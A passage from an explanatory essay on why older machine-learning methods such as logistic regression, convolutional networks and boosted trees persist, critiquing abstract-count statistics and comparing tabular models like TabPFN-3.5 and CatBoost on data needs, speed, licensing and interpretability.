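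As with recurrent networks in language research, a falling share can hide steady or even rising use, because the total number of papers grew so fast. Méndez Isla and colleagues add to this effect in their yearly figures by dividing each paper's weight among the techniques it mentions. An abstract that mentions only logistic regression counts as one full paper for it. If a later abstract reports the same analysis but also mentions "machine learning" and "deep learning", logistic regression gets only a third. Its share can therefore fall because abstracts now list more terms, even if just as many people use it.

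They tried to check whether the decline was absolute as well as relative by comparing each technique's growth with the growth of all papers in the same area of science. A ratio below one means the technique is growing more slowly than the area. The ratios for linear and logistic regression have fallen to about one or lower, and in the health and social sciences they are now below one. But if papers in an area grow by 5% a year and those with logistic regression by 3%, the ratio is 0.98 and the number of papers with logistic regression still rises by a third in ten years. According to the chart's caption, the comparison starts from the technique's share of machine learning papers, which makes a low ratio even weaker evidence of shrinking use.

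The decline in mentions of convolutional networks calls for the same caution. Méndez Isla and colleagues suggest that transformers made these networks redundant for many tasks, but a count of abstracts can't establish that. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, a convolutional network matched vision transformers at large scale, which is evidence against the claim of redundancy. Some researchers may also have stopped naming convolutional networks in their abstracts because using them had become routine.

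### Little data, low cost and readable results

Older methods used to win most reliably when data was scarce. In 2017, for example, statistical translation beat neural translation on small collections of text. Pretraining has removed much of this advantage. BERT made its largest gains where labelled examples were few, and on TabArena's smaller tables TabPFN-3.5 is more than 400 Elo points ahead of the best boosted trees. Scarce data now favours older methods mainly where no suitable pretrained model exists. BM25 has a similar advantage because it needs no training examples to search a new collection.

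With default settings, CatBoost makes predictions about 20 times faster than TabPFN-3.5, even though CatBoost ran on an ordinary processor and Prior Labs timed TabPFN-3.5, its own model, on a powerful graphics card. That speed matters to a company that has to judge millions of card payments as they happen, but hardly at all to a clinic with 50 patients a day. However, tuning CatBoost takes more than 700 times as long as preparing TabPFN-3.5, so the pretrained model is quicker for someone who needs an answer only once.

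*Pocket Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, distils pretrained models into boosted trees by training the trees to imitate the larger models. The trees run on ordinary processors. If this works well, boosted trees could stay in wide use for years as a fast way to use what a transformer has learned.

Licences and software also affect the choice. Anyone may download TabPFN-3.5 for research, but a company has to pay to use it in a product or for its own commercial decisions. The main libraries for boosted trees are free for any use. Licensing can't fully explain why people still use trees, since TabICLv2, an open pretrained model, is also well ahead of them on TabArena. Erickson and colleagues think the most common reason people preferred trees to deep learning was that the software for deep learning on tables was badly written and poorly maintained. If they are right, accuracy had little to do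 with many people's choice of trees, and better software may change their minds.

The need for readable results keeps fewer older methods in use than people often assume. A doctor can check the weights in a logistic regression or follow the questions in one small decision tree. Nobody can follow several hundred boosted trees that each adjust the last one's answer, so a boosted model is little easier to interpret than a neural network. The shares that Méndez Isla and colleagues report suggest that even in medicine, more of the new work now uses models that nobody can read. Some of these models may have replaced a logistic regression, but others do work that logistic regression never did, such as reading scans automatically.
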